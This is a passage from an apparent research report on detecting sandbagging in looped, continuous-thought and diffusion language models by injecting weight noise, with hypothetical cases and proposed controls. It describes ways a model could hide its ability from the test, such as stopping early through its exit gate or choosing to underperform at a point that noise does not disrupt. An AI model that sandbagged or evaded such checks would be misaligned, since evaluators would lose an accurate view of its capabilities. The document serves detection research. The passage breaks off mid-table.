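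For most of the small models, though, amplification seems to matter less than the size of the error on a single pass. Kolawole and colleagues tested how well different measurements distinguish puzzle models that collapsed from those that survived. When they compared a collapsed model with a surviving one, the collapsed model had the larger single-pass error δ about 97% of the time. The factor by which the loop amplifies the error was larger in the collapsed model 51% of the time, which is no better than chance.

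### Where the noise enters the loop

The same amount of noise can have very different effects in different parts of the model. Huginn's looped core consists of residual layers, which add their output to their input, so the old state passes through even if the addition is slightly wrong. The adapter before the core is a single matrix that mixes the state with the prompt vector and replaces the state with the result, so no intact copy of the state remains to dilute an error there.

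Li measured how often the altered Huginn's most likely next token matched the original's, after one pass and after 32:

| Alteration | After 1 pass | After 32 passes |
|---|---|---|
| None, but a different random starting state | 68.8% | 98.9% |
| Core rounded to 4 bits | 68.4% | 87.9% |
| Adapter rounded to 4 bits | 24.8% | 10.5% |
| One fixed draw of Gaussian weight noise, as large as the adapter's rounding error | 49.3% | 25.0% |

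The last row is the closest of these measurements to a weight-noise test on a looped language model. The damage grew over the passes, but the test covers only one noise draw at one strength. It also measures agreement with the original model rather than accuracy, so a sandbagging model that began to answer correctly would also show lower agreement.

Li tested how much of the adapter's damage came from feedback by removing the error inherited from earlier passes before each new pass. Final agreement rose from 10.4% to 69.2%, so feedback caused most of the damage.

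These results may explain why Li saw Huginn's GSM8K accuracy fall from 34% to 0% with 4-bit weights, while Kolawole and colleagues saw it fall only from 42% to 33%. Li rounded the adapter as well as the core. If Kolawole and colleagues rounded only the core, the two findings are consistent.

Where the weights are changed also matters in the low-rank variant of the test. When Li applied random rank-4 changes of equal size, agreement was 71.8% for changes to the adapter and 95.8% for changes to the core.

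Many looped models also have layers that run only once. In a re-read loop, noise in the opening layers produces a slightly wrong prompt vector, which enters every pass and so acts like a change in *b*. Noise in the looped block can change both *a* and *b*, and noise in the closing layers affects only the final readout. A single σ for the whole model mixes these effects. Testers could separate them by adding noise to the looped block in one sweep and to the other layers in another. This comparison would not be possible on Ouro, which loops its entire stack of layers.

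### How closely rounding resembles random noise

When the errors are small, rounding and Gaussian noise of similar size can do similar damage. Gaussian noise at 10% of the weights' standard deviation raised DEQ-Transformer's perplexity from 23.1 to 23.8, and rounding with an average error of 9% raised it to 23.7.

Larger rounding errors can do more harm than noise because they have structure. In Huginn, rounding the adapter left much less agreement than random noise of the same size. In Li's experiments on Parcae-1.3B, plain 4-bit rounding raised perplexity from 19.6 to 51.3, while a method that chose how to round based on all eight passes kept it at 20.8 with the same number of bits and the same loop. In TRM, weight errors that mostly shared a sign halved accuracy at about a quarter of the strength at which ordinary Gaussian noise did. The rounding studies may therefore exaggerate how fragile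 a looped model is to the noise used in the test.

These studies also measure only one of the two quantities in the earlier toy model, the ability that remains under noise. None of the models they tested was sandbagging, so the studies don't show how much weight error it takes to stop a looped model from sandbagging.

### What this means for the test

The useful noise scale can vary between architectures. In the experiments of Kolawole and colleagues, the noise that halved accuracy ranged from 0.13 to 1.7 times the standard deviation of the weights. If that standard deviation were 0.02, σ would range from 0.0026 to 0.034. Tice and colleagues stopped their sweep at 0.01, which would be too low for the most noise-tolerant of these models. It makes more sense to scale the noise to the weights in each matrix and increase it until the score collapses.

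The test can still work if looping only amplifies the effect of the noise. Suppose an ordinary model stops underperforming at σ = 0.002 and loses its ability at 0.004. If looping makes the same noise four times as damaging to both the underperformance and the ability, the two points move to 0.0005 and 0.001. The best score and φ stay the same, and a sweep in steps of 0.0001 still detects the rise in score, though a coarser sweep might miss it.

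The result changes if looping affects the decision to underperform and the ability to answer unequally. In the single-number loop with *a* = 0.9, suppose the model decides to underperform on the first pass but finishes working out the answer on the 32nd. Suppose also that the decision fails when the state is off by 0.02 and the ability fails when it is off by 0.05. Breaking the decision takes an error of 0.02 per pass, but an error of only 0.0052 per pass adds up to 0.05 by the 32nd pass. The ability therefore fails first, and the test doesn't detect the sandbagging. If the model reached both the decision and the answer on the first pass, the decision would fail first and the score could rise.

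The test would work better if the model worked out the answer early and suppressed it late, because the suppression would then have to withstand the accumulated error. Answer tokens settle early in most looped models, but this fits either an early decision to sandbag or a decision made together with the answer, so it does not show which case is more likely.

Testers should run the noise sweep with the same number of passes as the evaluation. *LOOPY* (Li et al.) compared 20 rounding settings on Ouro-1.4B with one to four passes and found that their ranking changed with the number of passes. A noise pattern that raises the score after two passes may therefore lower it after four.

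Small gains also need to be compared with chance. When Kolawole and colleagues ran Recurrent-OLMo-2 for eight passes, it solved 44 of 100 problems with unrounded weights and 51 with weights rounded to 8 bits. The improvement ratio was 1.16, higher than the average for the sandbagged tasks in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. But the model was not sandbagging, and with 4 or 16 passes the same rounding changed its score by at most two points.

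## How adaptive depth can imitate or hide the signal

The sweeps described so far run a looped model for a set number of passes. With adaptive depth, weight noise can change that number as well as the computation within each pass. An honest model may score higher because noise made it stop at a better point. A sandbagging model may keep its low score because noise did not affect how it stops. These problems can arise in Ouro and LoopUS, which have exit gates, but not in Inkling 2 Mini or GLM-5.4, whose depth is fixed.

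### How an exit gate stops the loop

Ouro's gate is a single linear layer, as Zhu, Wang and colleagues explain in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025). After each pass, it multiplies each of the 2,048 numbers in the state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into λ, the probability of stopping now if the token has not stopped yet. The probability of having stopped by pass *t* is then

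*C*ₜ = 1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₜ).

The token exits on the first pass at which *C* reaches a threshold *q*, or on the last pass allowed. For example, if λ is 0.2 on the first pass and 0.4 on the second, *C* rises from 0.2 to 0.52. With *q* = 0.5, the token exits after two passes. If noise lowers the second λ from 0.4 to 0.35, *C* is 0.48 after two passes, and the token goes through a third.

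A little noise is enough to do this. If the numbers in the state are about 1 in size, noise in the gate's weights typically changes the total by σ × √2,048, or about 45σ. At σ = 0.005 that is 0.23, enough to move λ from 0.4 to 0.35. Adding noise only to the other weights would not solve the problem, because that noise changes the gate's input.

The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) calls this rule Q-exit and contrasts it with Adaptive Computation Time, an older method that blends the states from several passes. A small change in λ changes a blended result slightly, but under Q-exit it either changes nothing or switches the answer to that of a different pass.

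Noise changes the exit more often when more tokens have scores close to the threshold. *Amortized-Precision Quantization for Early-Exit Vision Transformers* (Fang, Chen and Chen, 2026) derives a limit on how often errors change the decision to stop in image models that exit once an intermediate prediction is confident enough. An error can reverse that decision only if it is at least as large as the distance between the score and the threshold. If 10% of inputs are within 0.05 of the threshold and the error exceeds 0.05 for 4% of inputs, the decision changes for at most 14% of inputs. The same argument applies to a looped model's gate, although the percentages would have to be measured.

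The closest such measurement comes from LoopQ, where Fang and colleagues ran a 4-bit Ouro-1.4B with its gate switched on. The model averaged 3.04 passes at *q* = 0.25, with accuracy 1.3 percentage points lower than with all four passes, and 3.59 passes at *q* = 0.5, with accuracy 0.5 points lower. These figures describe only the rounded model, so they do not show how much rounding changed the exit points.

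A gate's probabilities can also misrepresent how long the model runs. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (Wu, Heo and Tan, Apple, 2026) reports on looped models trained with up to eight passes and a common type of gate. In a model with 370 million parameters, the stopping probabilities implied an average of 3.7 passes, but the model ran an average of 7.8 with a 90% threshold on cumulative stopping probability. A token with more than a 10% probability of reaching the last pass has to run all eight, however low its average. A tester should therefore record the pass on which each token actually stops.

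### How much the number of passes matters

Zhu and colleagues switched off the gate and ran Ouro at fixed depths from one to eight passes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. OlympiadBench and AIME are sets of competition problems. The Thinking models have extra training in written reasoning.

| Model and benchmark | 1 pass | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B, MMLU | 41 | 60 | 67 | 67 | 66 | 64 |
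| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, OlympiadBench | 2 | 60 | 71 | 72 | 69 | 67 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, OlympiadBench | 19 | 69 | 76 | 76 | 69 | 39 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 3 | 52 | 70 | 65 | 56 | 39 |

On AIME 2024, reducing the passes from four to three raised the score from 64.7% to 70.3%, an improvement ratio of 1.09, which is about the average for sandbagged tasks in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. This gain may be due to chance, because AIME 2024 has only 30 questions and the other three rows show no similar gain. The decline beyond four passes is clearer. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking's OlympiadBench score fell by nearly half between four passes and eight, so an honest model running for eight passes could almost double its score by stopping at four.

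Olszowiec and colleagues instead measured how well each pass predicts the next token of a prompt. Running Ouro-1.4B for two passes beyond its training depth lowered accuracy from 0.605 to 0.580. On most datasets, the Thinking models predicted prompts best on pass one or two. In the smaller Thinking model, the later passes changed 9.1% of token predictions from right to wrong and 7.0% from wrong to right.

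This can be consistent with the table, where the Thinking models do very badly after one pass, because solving a problem is different from predicting the text of its prompt, and small differences add up over a long solution. If the first pass picks the same token as the last one 80% of the time, and each match is independent, the two agree on ten tokens in a row only 11% of the time. A model can therefore choose most of its tokens on the first pass and still need several passes to solve a problem. Accuracy at predicting prompts is a poor guide to how a change in depth will affect an exam score.

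Ouro's gate tends to fire long after the answer token has settled. Olszowiec and colleagues found an average delay of 3.2 to 4.1 passes, while in LoopUS, which settled 96% of its answer tokens by the second pass, the delay was 16.6. The exit can therefore shift somewhat without changing the answer. If a token settles on the first pass, for example, it stays the same whether the loop exits on the third pass or the fourth. A shift affects only tokens that are still changing, although a different token early in a long answer can change the rest of it. Olszowiec and colleagues ran every loop to the end, so their study does not show what happens when the gate stops the loop early.

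*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) tested Ouro-1.4B with early stopping on four multiple-choice benchmarks. The model's gate, which decides when to stop, reduced the average number of passes from 4 to between 2.5 and 3.2, and accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. If noise made the model go back to running all four passes and did no damage, the improvement ratio would be at most 1.02. The gate therefore has little room to cause a false alarm on short answers at normal depths. There is more room with long written answers or at depths beyond those used in training.

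The design of the loop also affects how much a change in depth hurts performance. Li and colleagues trained a standard loop and their rectified one with eight passes, then ran both with between 2 and 32. The standard loop's perplexity rose from 11.1 at eight passes to 21.6 at two and 57.7 at 32. The rectified loop's perplexity rose less, from 10.8 at eight passes to 13.9 at two and 17.7 at 32. At 32 passes, the standard loop averaged 38.1% accuracy on ten benchmarks and the rectified loop averaged 42.9%. A design like this should make changes in depth less likely to imitate a sandbagging signal. However, both models receive the planned number of passes as an input, and the rectified loop adjusts its steps to match. An exit gate that interrupts an eight-pass run after two passes could therefore do more harm than planning for two passes did in these tests.

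### Hypothetical case: an honest model that stops sooner

Suppose an honest model may run up to eight passes. It gets 70% of questions right after three passes and 40% after eight, much like Ouro-2.6B-Thinking on AIME 2024. Its gate stops 20% of questions after three passes and lets the rest run to eight. If both groups are equally hard, the model scores

0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%.

Now noise lowers accuracy by two percentage points at both depths, but it also raises the stopping probabilities, so that 60% of questions stop after three passes. The score becomes

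0.6 × 68% + 0.4 × 38% = 56%.

The improvement ratio is 1.22, even though the noise made every pass slightly worse and the model was never hiding anything. The change in depth added 12 points of accuracy, and the noise damage removed two. A tester who looked only at the ratio would wrongly flag the model for sandbagging. With depth fixed, accuracy falls from 70% to 68% after three passes and from 40% to 38% after eight.

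The original 46% is still benign under-elicitation. The model can do better with fewer passes, and the noise revealed that its gate is badly set.

### Hypothetical case: a model that underperforms by stopping early

Suppose a model can answer 80% of questions about dangerous chemistry after four passes but only 30% after one. Whenever it recognises such a question, its state pushes the gate's λ to 0.95 and it stops after the first pass. The passes contain no deliberate mistakes. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's OlympiadBench scores of 2% after one pass and 72% after four suggest that a model could hide much of its ability this way. Stopping after two passes would look less suspicious, because the model would still score 60%.

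Noise might lengthen the computation. Suppose it makes 60% of the questions run for all four passes, while the rest stop after one. If accuracy falls to 70% at four passes and 28% at one, the model scores about 53%. The ratio is 1.77, so the test correctly flags the model.

But noise might also leave the exit unchanged. With *q* = 0.5, the model runs a second pass only if λ falls from 0.95 to below 0.5. That requires lowering the gate's total by about 2.9, which is 13 times the typical effect of noise in the gate's weights at σ = 0.005. Changes to the state could add to that effect, but they could also ruin the computation first. If the model keeps stopping after one pass, its score falls from 30% to 28%, and the test detects nothing.

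| Hypothetical model | Gate on, no noise | Gate on, with noise | φ | Full depth, no noise | Full depth, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, stops sooner under noise | 46% | 56% | 1.22 | 40% | 38% |
| Sandbagging, runs longer under noise | 30% | 53% | 1.77 | 80% | 70% |
| Sandbagging, gate unaffected | 30% | 28% | 0.93 | 80% | 70% |

None of the three models improves under noise at full depth. A tester who dismissed every gain that vanishes at fixed depth would correctly clear the honest model, but would also clear both sandbagging models. The tester can identify those two by their score without noise, which jumps from 30% to 80% when the gate is switched off.

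### Scoring at fixed depth

Popescu and colleagues test the sequence of states separately from the rule that picks one of them. They use forced exits, which means they ignore the gate and score the model's answer after every pass. In one experiment, they trained small models with up to six passes on a modular arithmetic task. A model whose gate also influenced its training got 76% right, even after all six passes. Fitting a new gate to the frozen states of such a model did not help, because the problem was in the states. A model trained without a gate got 100% right and needed 1.3 passes on average when it stopped as soon as it was confident.

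The same separation works for a weight-noise test:

1. Before adding any noise, score the model with its gate on and at several fixed depths. If a fixed depth does much better than the gate, find out why the gate stops where it does.
2. At every noise scale and seed, score the model again with the gate on and at the same fixed depths, and record the pass on which each token exits.
3. Check whether a gain with the gate on also appears at a fixed depth. If it does, noise has improved the computation itself. If it does not, check whether the exit times have moved.

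For questions with single-token answers, the tester can run a more exact check by taking the noised model's answer at the depth where the original model stopped on each question. In the honest model example, this gives 0.2 × 68% + 0.8 × 38% = 44%, slightly below the original 46%, so the apparent gain came entirely from the change in depth. The tester could also measure the gate's own contribution by adding noise only to its weights, which are a tiny fraction of the total.

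A large gap between the gated score and the best fixed depth does not prove intent. Zhu and colleagues trained Ouro's gate to stop when another pass would hardly improve the next-token prediction, which is a different goal from answering exam questions correctly. It would be more suspicious if the gate stopped early on dangerous chemistry but not on equally difficult harmless chemistry.

#### What it costs

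Testing a single-token answer at fixed depths takes little compute. Ouro's state after two passes does not depend on whether a third follows, so one run of four passes gives the answers at all four depths. The rectified loop needs a separate run for each depth because its steps depend on the total number of steps.

Written answers also need separate runs, since each depth may produce different text. Running Ouro at one, two, three and four passes takes ten passes per token, and the run with the gate on adds up to four more. If the answers are equally long, the sweep, including the gated run, takes at least 3.5 times as much computation as the gated run alone. Running time should grow about as much, since Popescu and colleagues measured 616 milliseconds for an ARC-Challenge question with four passes and 409 with an average of 2.65. Testers can save computation by using only the training depth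 and one or two shallower ones. The check without noise takes much less computation than the sweep, and it is the part that would detect a model that sandbags by stopping early.

#### What it misses

A fixed-depth run does not perform quite the same computation as a gated run with the same average depth. A token that stops early leaves no attention keys and values for later tokens to use on the passes it skipped. One model that Wu and colleagues trained did better than a comparison model without a gate when these gaps were filled with the token's last keys and values, but worse when they were left empty. In Ouro, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 79% to 19% when later tokens could use only the first-pass keys and values of generated tokens, but stayed at 79% when they could use only the last-pass ones. Testers should therefore fill the gaps in the same way throughout the sweep. They should also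 keep the batch size constant, because in some systems a stopped token keeps computing until the slowest token in its batch has finished.

Some models also do badly at a fixed depth for reasons unrelated to sandbagging. The models whose gates predicted 3.7 passes and ran 7.8 were trained on a weighted blend of all the states. Reading out a single state instead made their predictions much worse, by almost as much as the difference between the largest and smallest models in the study. A low score at an untrained depth is therefore weak evidence about ability.

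A model could also work out the right answer early and replace it with a wrong one on a later pass. Forced exits would show the right answer disappearing, but this also happens in honest models. Olszowiec and colleagues found that for 3 to 11% of prompt tokens, an earlier pass predicted the right token and the last pass did not. Comparing the pattern with the one on similar questions that the model has no reason to fail would help distinguish sandbagging from this ordinary behavior.

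Finally, a model may underperform in the same way at every depth, for example by choosing a wrong answer on the first pass and keeping it. Fixing the depth then removes the gate as a source of error, but the test still works only if weight noise disrupts the underperformance, and it mostly failed to do so in ordinary models trained to sandbag.

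## Noise in continuous-thought and diffusion language models

A looped model finishes its repeated passes before it produces a token. Continuous-thought models instead carry vectors from one generation step to the next, and diffusion language models carry a half-finished text. No one has published a weight-noise test on a sandbagging model of either type, so conclusions about sandbagging in them are untested inferences.

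### How an error travels through continuous thoughts

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied Coconut and a similar model, CODI. After the question, a special token switches the model to latent reasoning, in which it uses its final vector as the next input instead of a word's vector. After a fixed number of these steps, six in their experiments, a second special token switches the model back to text. CODI also sends each vector through a small extra network before using it as input.

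Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026) point out in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* that written reasoning removes small errors along the way. If noise shifts an intermediate result from 42 to 42.3, an ordinary model still writes "42" and starts its next step from exactly 42, while a continuous-thought model passes on 42.3.

How much noise it takes to change a written token depends on the model's confidence. If the model gives its most likely token a probability of 99%, that token's logit is at least ln(99) ≈ 4.6 above the next one. At 60%, the gap can be as small as ln(1.5) ≈ 0.4.

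For continuous thoughts, Zou and colleagues derive a formula for the build-up of error. If every step adds fresh noise with standard deviation σ to each of the *d* numbers in the vector, the expected squared error after *M* thoughts is

*d*σ² · (1 + *L*² + *L*⁴ + … + *L*^(2(*M*−1))).

This is an upper limit, since *L* is the largest factor by which a step can multiply a difference. After six thoughts, the typical error is at most 1.6 times that of a single step if *L* is 0.8, and 4.2 times if *L* is 1.2. Weight noise repeats the same error at every step, so the error can build up faster.

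The formula also assumes that each thought depends only on the previous one. In Coconut, each thought can draw on the prompt and all earlier thoughts, so later thoughts can still use the question after an error, but the error can also affect them directly. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) changed one thought at a time and found that the effect often bypassed the thoughts in between. In Coconut, it often went straight from an early thought to the last one.

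Zou and colleagues tested their account by adding noise to GPT-2 models. The model that wrote out its reasoning kept its accuracy on GSM8K under weak noise, but its accuracy dropped sharply as the noise grew stronger. Coconut's GSM8K accuracy fell even under the weakest noise, although it held up fairly well on ProsQA, a logic task. The noise levels are not strictly comparable, because the researchers added noise to Coconut's continuous thoughts but, in the other model, only to the states just before it chose each token. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) supports the same explanation. Its model, which writes out some tokens between latent steps, kept more of its GSM8K accuracy under noise than Coconut did.

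### Whether the thoughts carry the reasoning

Adding noise to a model's thoughts can only reveal something if the model uses them. In *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning*, Wang, Vu and colleagues (2025) mixed random noise into the thoughts of a GPT-2 Coconut model and let it try each GSM8K question five times. At least one try was right on 39.2% of questions without noise, 38.7% when noise made up 20% of the mixture, 20.3% at 60%, and 12.6% when noise replaced the thoughts entirely.

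A drop like this does not prove that the thoughts contained the reasoning, because random vectors may disrupt the model in other ways. A better test replaces the thoughts with vectors similar to those the model normally processes. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used the average thought at each position, which contains nothing specific to the question. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, swapped thoughts between questions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, kept the question but inserted thoughts that the model had produced after a misleading prefix.

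| Model and benchmark | Replacement | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut (Llama 3 8B), MMLU | another question's thoughts | 60.9% | 61.0% |
| Coconut (Llama-3.2-1B), ProsQA | average thoughts | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| CODI (Llama-3.2-1B), GSM8k-Aug | average thoughts | 56.0% | 31.0% |
| Coconut (GPT-2), GSM8k-Aug | average thoughts | 33.1% | 7.1% |
| CoLaR, GSM8K | thoughts from a misleading prompt | 27.3% | 1.0% |
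| RoT, GSM8K | thoughts from a misleading prompt | 24.3% | 23.7% |

The thoughts matter for arithmetic in most of these models but barely matter for logic puzzles. The MMLU result may partly reflect training, because Zhang and colleagues trained their models to use thoughts on a logic benchmark rather than on MMLU. Written reasoning had much more influence in the same experiment. Swapping it between questions lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%.

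Even the arithmetic results probably overstate what the thoughts contribute. With average thoughts, the GPT-2 Coconut model scored 7.1%, but a GPT-2 model that Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained to answer immediately scored 16.8%. The average thoughts must therefore have done more harm than just removing useful information. When the researchers trained each model to answer both with and without thoughts, skipping the thoughts changed Coconut's arithmetic accuracy by less than one percentage point.

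A collapse under noise may not mean that a model relies on the content of its thoughts. *CALR* (2026) tested RoT, which learns its vectors from images of written reasoning. Random vectors reduced RoT's accuracy from 43% to 1%, but thoughts taken from a different example left it at 42%, and a constant vector left it at 43%. The model needed vectors of the right kind, but their content hardly mattered. In a chess model, *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) also found that the effect depended on what replaced the thoughts. Noise of matching size did not measurably change how often the model made legal moves, whereas zeros reduced legal moves from 61% to 9%.

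This makes experiments that use zeros hard to interpret. Li, Bai and colleagues set one thought at a time to zero. This changed 10 to 20% or more of GSM8K answers in several models, but mostly under 10% of answers on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The difference between the tasks fits the replacement studies, but the zeros themselves may have caused some of the changes. The same doubt applies to *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026), which reports a sharp loss of performance after removing early thoughts.

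Noise can also change how a model solves a problem without changing whether it succeeds. In *Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows* (2026), strong noise made the thoughts almost unrelated to the originals and changed most of the resulting programs, but the share of coding problems solved fell only from 86.0% to 83.6%. In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026), image models sometimes scored slightly higher with uninformative vectors than with their own vectors, although nobody had trained them to underperform.

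#### Consequences for a sandbagging test

If a model does no reasoning in its continuous thoughts, adding noise only to them tests very little. Noise in the weights would still affect how the model reads the prompt and writes the answer, so the weight-noise test would probably work much as it does on an ordinary transformer. If the model does calculate in its thoughts, errors in them could destroy its ability to do the task before the noise stops it from underperforming. Neither prediction has been tested.

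In an experiment on refusals, Zhang and colleagues shifted a model's internal vectors so that a probe classified harmful requests as harmless. In Llama 3 8B, this produced the intended change in 5% of cases when they altered only Coconut's thoughts, 50% when they altered only written reasoning, and 100% when they altered every generated token. Refusal therefore did not seem to depend much on the thoughts. In a password-locked continuous-thought model, the decision to underperform might likewise be made while the model processes the prompt, but this is also untested.

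### One denoising run

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FAIR-Calib*, describe the denoising procedure for two widely used diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream:

1. The draft consists of the prompt followed by a fixed number of masks, which are blanks to fill. Some other designs start from random tokens instead.
2. The network reads the whole draft and gives every possible token a probability at every blank.
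3. The sampler, the procedure that turns these probabilities into text, fills some of the blanks and leaves the rest. LLaDA chooses the blanks where it is most confident, and Dream uses entropy, a measure of how widely the probabilities are spread.
4. The network reads the new draft, and the process repeats until no blanks remain.

For example, a model might be choosing between "A, Saturn" and "B, Jupiter" as the largest planet. On the first step, it gives B a probability of 52% and A 48%, and the sampler writes "B". On the next step, the draft already contains "B", so "Jupiter" is the obvious continuation. If a little noise had tipped the first choice to A, the model would probably have written "Saturn".

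Only the draft passes from one step to the next, so an error disappears, as it does in written reasoning, if it is too small to change a token or which positions are left blank. Weight noise causes a new error at the next step, and that error may change a token.

### Samplers that lock errors in and samplers that revise

LLaDA and Dream never change a token once they have written it. Huang and colleagues found that the sampler often writes tokens too early. At many positions, the model's most probable token kept changing for several steps after the sampler had written one. When a quantized model wrote a different token from the original model, its predictions typically diverged abruptly from the original's and stayed different.

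To count such changes, the researchers gave the rounded model the same drafts as the original and compared the tokens each would write. A standard rounding method changed 2.9 tokens per answer on average, and their own method, which protects these writing decisions, changed 1.9. Even a few changes can matter if they come early, because the tokens written later depend on them.

Other samplers can change tokens they have already written. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) distinguishes remasking, which turns a written token back into a blank, from revision, which overwrites it with another token. Remasking seems to be safer when the model has made a mistake. In experiments on LLaDA2.1-mini and other models, *Remask, Don't Replace* (2026) found that remasking worked better than replacement with every error-detection method it compared. Unlike a blank, a wrong replacement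 still gives the model misleading information about the other positions.

Wrong tokens are hard to find. ReMDM, an early remasking sampler, chooses which tokens to remask at random. If 5 of 100 tokens are wrong and it remasks 10, it removes on average half a wrong token and 9.5 correct ones. *Guided Star-Shaped Masked Diffusion* (2025) and *Don't Settle Too Early* (2025) both report that random remasking therefore needs many extra steps, and both train a model to choose the tokens instead. A diffusion model's own confidence is a poor guide because standard training does not teach the model to judge tokens already in the draft.

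Revision may correct some errors caused by weight noise, especially early tokens that look wrong once the rest of the answer is filled in. But the same noised network generates the replacements, and noise can also make it worse at selecting which tokens to replace. These samplers are designed to correct a model's ordinary mistakes, so their results do not measure how well they correct errors caused by altered weights.

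A sampler that revises tokens could make sandbagging either harder or easier to detect with noise. With a sampler that freezes tokens, noise might only have to disrupt the underperformance when the model writes the answer letter. Revision would give the model more chances to replace a correct letter with a wrong one. But it could also repair noise damage to the model's ability, which would make a rise in score easier to see. Neither effect has been tested directly.

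### Rounding errors in diffusion language models

As with looped models, most measurements of altered weights come from quantization. Huang and colleagues rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits. The table compares plain rounding, QuaRot (an existing method that rotates the numbers first to reduce rounding errors), and their own method, FAIR-Calib. PIQA tests physical common sense, and BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions.

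| Model and benchmark | Unrounded | Plain rounding | QuaRot | FAIR-Calib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-Base, GSM8K | 76.2% | 16.8% | 49.5% | 66.6% |
| Dream-Base, PIQA | 75.4% | 61.7% | 72.5% | 73.1% |
| LLaDA-Base, GSM8K | 68.9% | 35.0% | 57.4% | 64.8% |
| LLaDA-Instruct, GSM8K | 70.4% | 61.7% | 67.1% | 69.6% |
| LLaDA-Base, BoolQ | 63.7% | 64.0% | 65.7% | 62.7% |

Milder rounding does little harm. In *Quantization Meets dLLMs* (2025), one method with 8-bit weights and activations reduced LLaDA-8B's performance by an average of only 0.3%. *DLLMQuant* (2025) argues that rounding errors grow geometrically over the denoising steps. That may be true once wrong tokens enter the draft, but the 8-bit result suggests that small errors at each step don't ruin an answer, even over many steps. None of these figures isolates the effect of rounding the weights, and in looped models most of the damage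 came from rounding activations.

The BoolQ result is weak evidence that perturbation tests can raise false alarms. QuaRot raised LLaDA-Base's score by two percentage points, an improvement ratio of 1.03, although nobody had trained the model to sandbag. The instruction-tuned version scores 88.4% on BoolQ, so the base model's low score may partly be due to benign under-elicitation.

### Separating weight noise from sampling randomness

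A weight-noise test is easiest to interpret when the unaltered model always gives the same answer to the same question. Diffusion models often do not, because the sampler may draw tokens at random or fill blanks in a random order. Coconut normally produces the same thoughts for the same question, but researchers can make them vary with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network.

Wang and colleagues did this with their honest Coconut model. A single run solved 31.1% of GSM8K questions, while 44.4% were solved in at least one of 32 runs. A tester who counted any correct run as a solve would get a ratio of 1.43 between the two scores, almost the same as for the sandbagging Llama-8b. The most common answer across the 32 runs was correct on only 32.2% of questions.

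The weight-noise test picks the best complete run, which still inflates the score, though less. Suppose an honest model has an independent 50% chance of getting each of 100 questions right. Its score has a standard deviation of five percentage points across runs, and the best of 500 runs will be around 65%. The improvement ratio is then 1.3 without any weight noise. The effect is smaller if the model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong.

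The number of denoising steps also affects accuracy. Suppose a model has to name a Californian city in two words, and "San Francisco" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely. If the sampler fills both blanks in one step and draws the words independently, half of its answers will be mixtures such as "San Angeles". If it takes two steps, the second word can match the first. Some samplers fill every blank for which the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. Noise that lowers this confidence would make them take more steps, which alone could raise an honest model's score, much as a changed exit gate can raise a looped model's score.

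#### The control without weight noise

To measure what the weight noise adds, testers can repeat every run without it:

1. Fix the number of steps, the length of the answer, the rule for filling blanks and all other sampling settings.
2. Give each draw of weight noise its own sampling seed, and run the noised model on all the questions.
3. Run the unaltered model with the same sampling seed and the same settings.
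4. Compare the average scores of the two sets of runs, and compare the best noised run with the best unaltered one.

In the coin-toss example, this means 500 runs with noise and 500 without. If the best noised run scores 66% and the best unaltered run scores 65%, the test shows no effect of noise, even though 66% is 1.32 times the model's average score. If the best noised run scores 85%, sampling luck is not a plausible explanation, but the noise may still have corrected benign under-elicitation, as in ordinary models.

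The program should use separate random generators for the weight noise and for sampling. Otherwise, generating the noise changes the random numbers that the sampler receives, and the two runs no longer match. Separate generators with matching seeds make the sampling conditions equal, but the runs will still diverge once their tokens differ, so their answers may not match.

Running more sampling seeds for each noise draw makes the comparison more precise without hiding the effect of the weights. Ingolfsson and colleagues found that averaging over random runs did not fix their 4-bit puzzle models, because the rounding error pushed every run in a similar direction. The effect of a fixed draw of weight noise should likewise remain after averaging over seeds.

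If noise raises a diffusion model's score, testers can adapt the method that Huang and colleagues used to count changed tokens. Testers give the noised model the unaltered model's draft from just before the answer letter is filled in, then check which letter it produces. If the letter changes from wrong to correct, noise has affected that prediction directly. If the same wrong letter appears, the gain in the full run came from different earlier tokens or a different order of filling the blanks. This test could help locate deliberate underperformance in a diffusion model, but it is untested on a model that sandbags.

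## Controls and thresholds for a usable test

A model's score can rise under noise because the noise disrupts sandbagging, but also because of luck, a better answer format or a change in the number of passes. Before treating a rise as evidence of sandbagging, an evaluator has to know how large a rise those other causes can produce in the same kind of model. Nobody has published those measurements for a latent-reasoning model, but simple statistics and experiments on ordinary models show what the evaluator would need.

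### How far luck can lift the best score

The improvement ratio φ uses the best score from a whole sweep, and the best of many scores is usually a lucky one. The sweep in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* has 101 noise scales, counting zero, and five seeds, which gives 505 scores. Suppose an honest model answers 66.7% of questions correctly, the test has 30 questions, and noise does not affect the model's ability at all. One standard error, the typical distance between a score and the true accuracy, is then

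√(0.667 × 0.333 / 30) ≈ 0.086, or 8.6 percentage points.

If the 505 scores were independent, the best would be about three standard errors higher, at roughly 27 correct answers instead of 20, so the ratio would be near 1.4 even without sandbagging.

The table gives the expected ratio from luck alone under the same assumptions.

| Questions | Model that scores 67% | Model that scores 20% |
|---|---|---|
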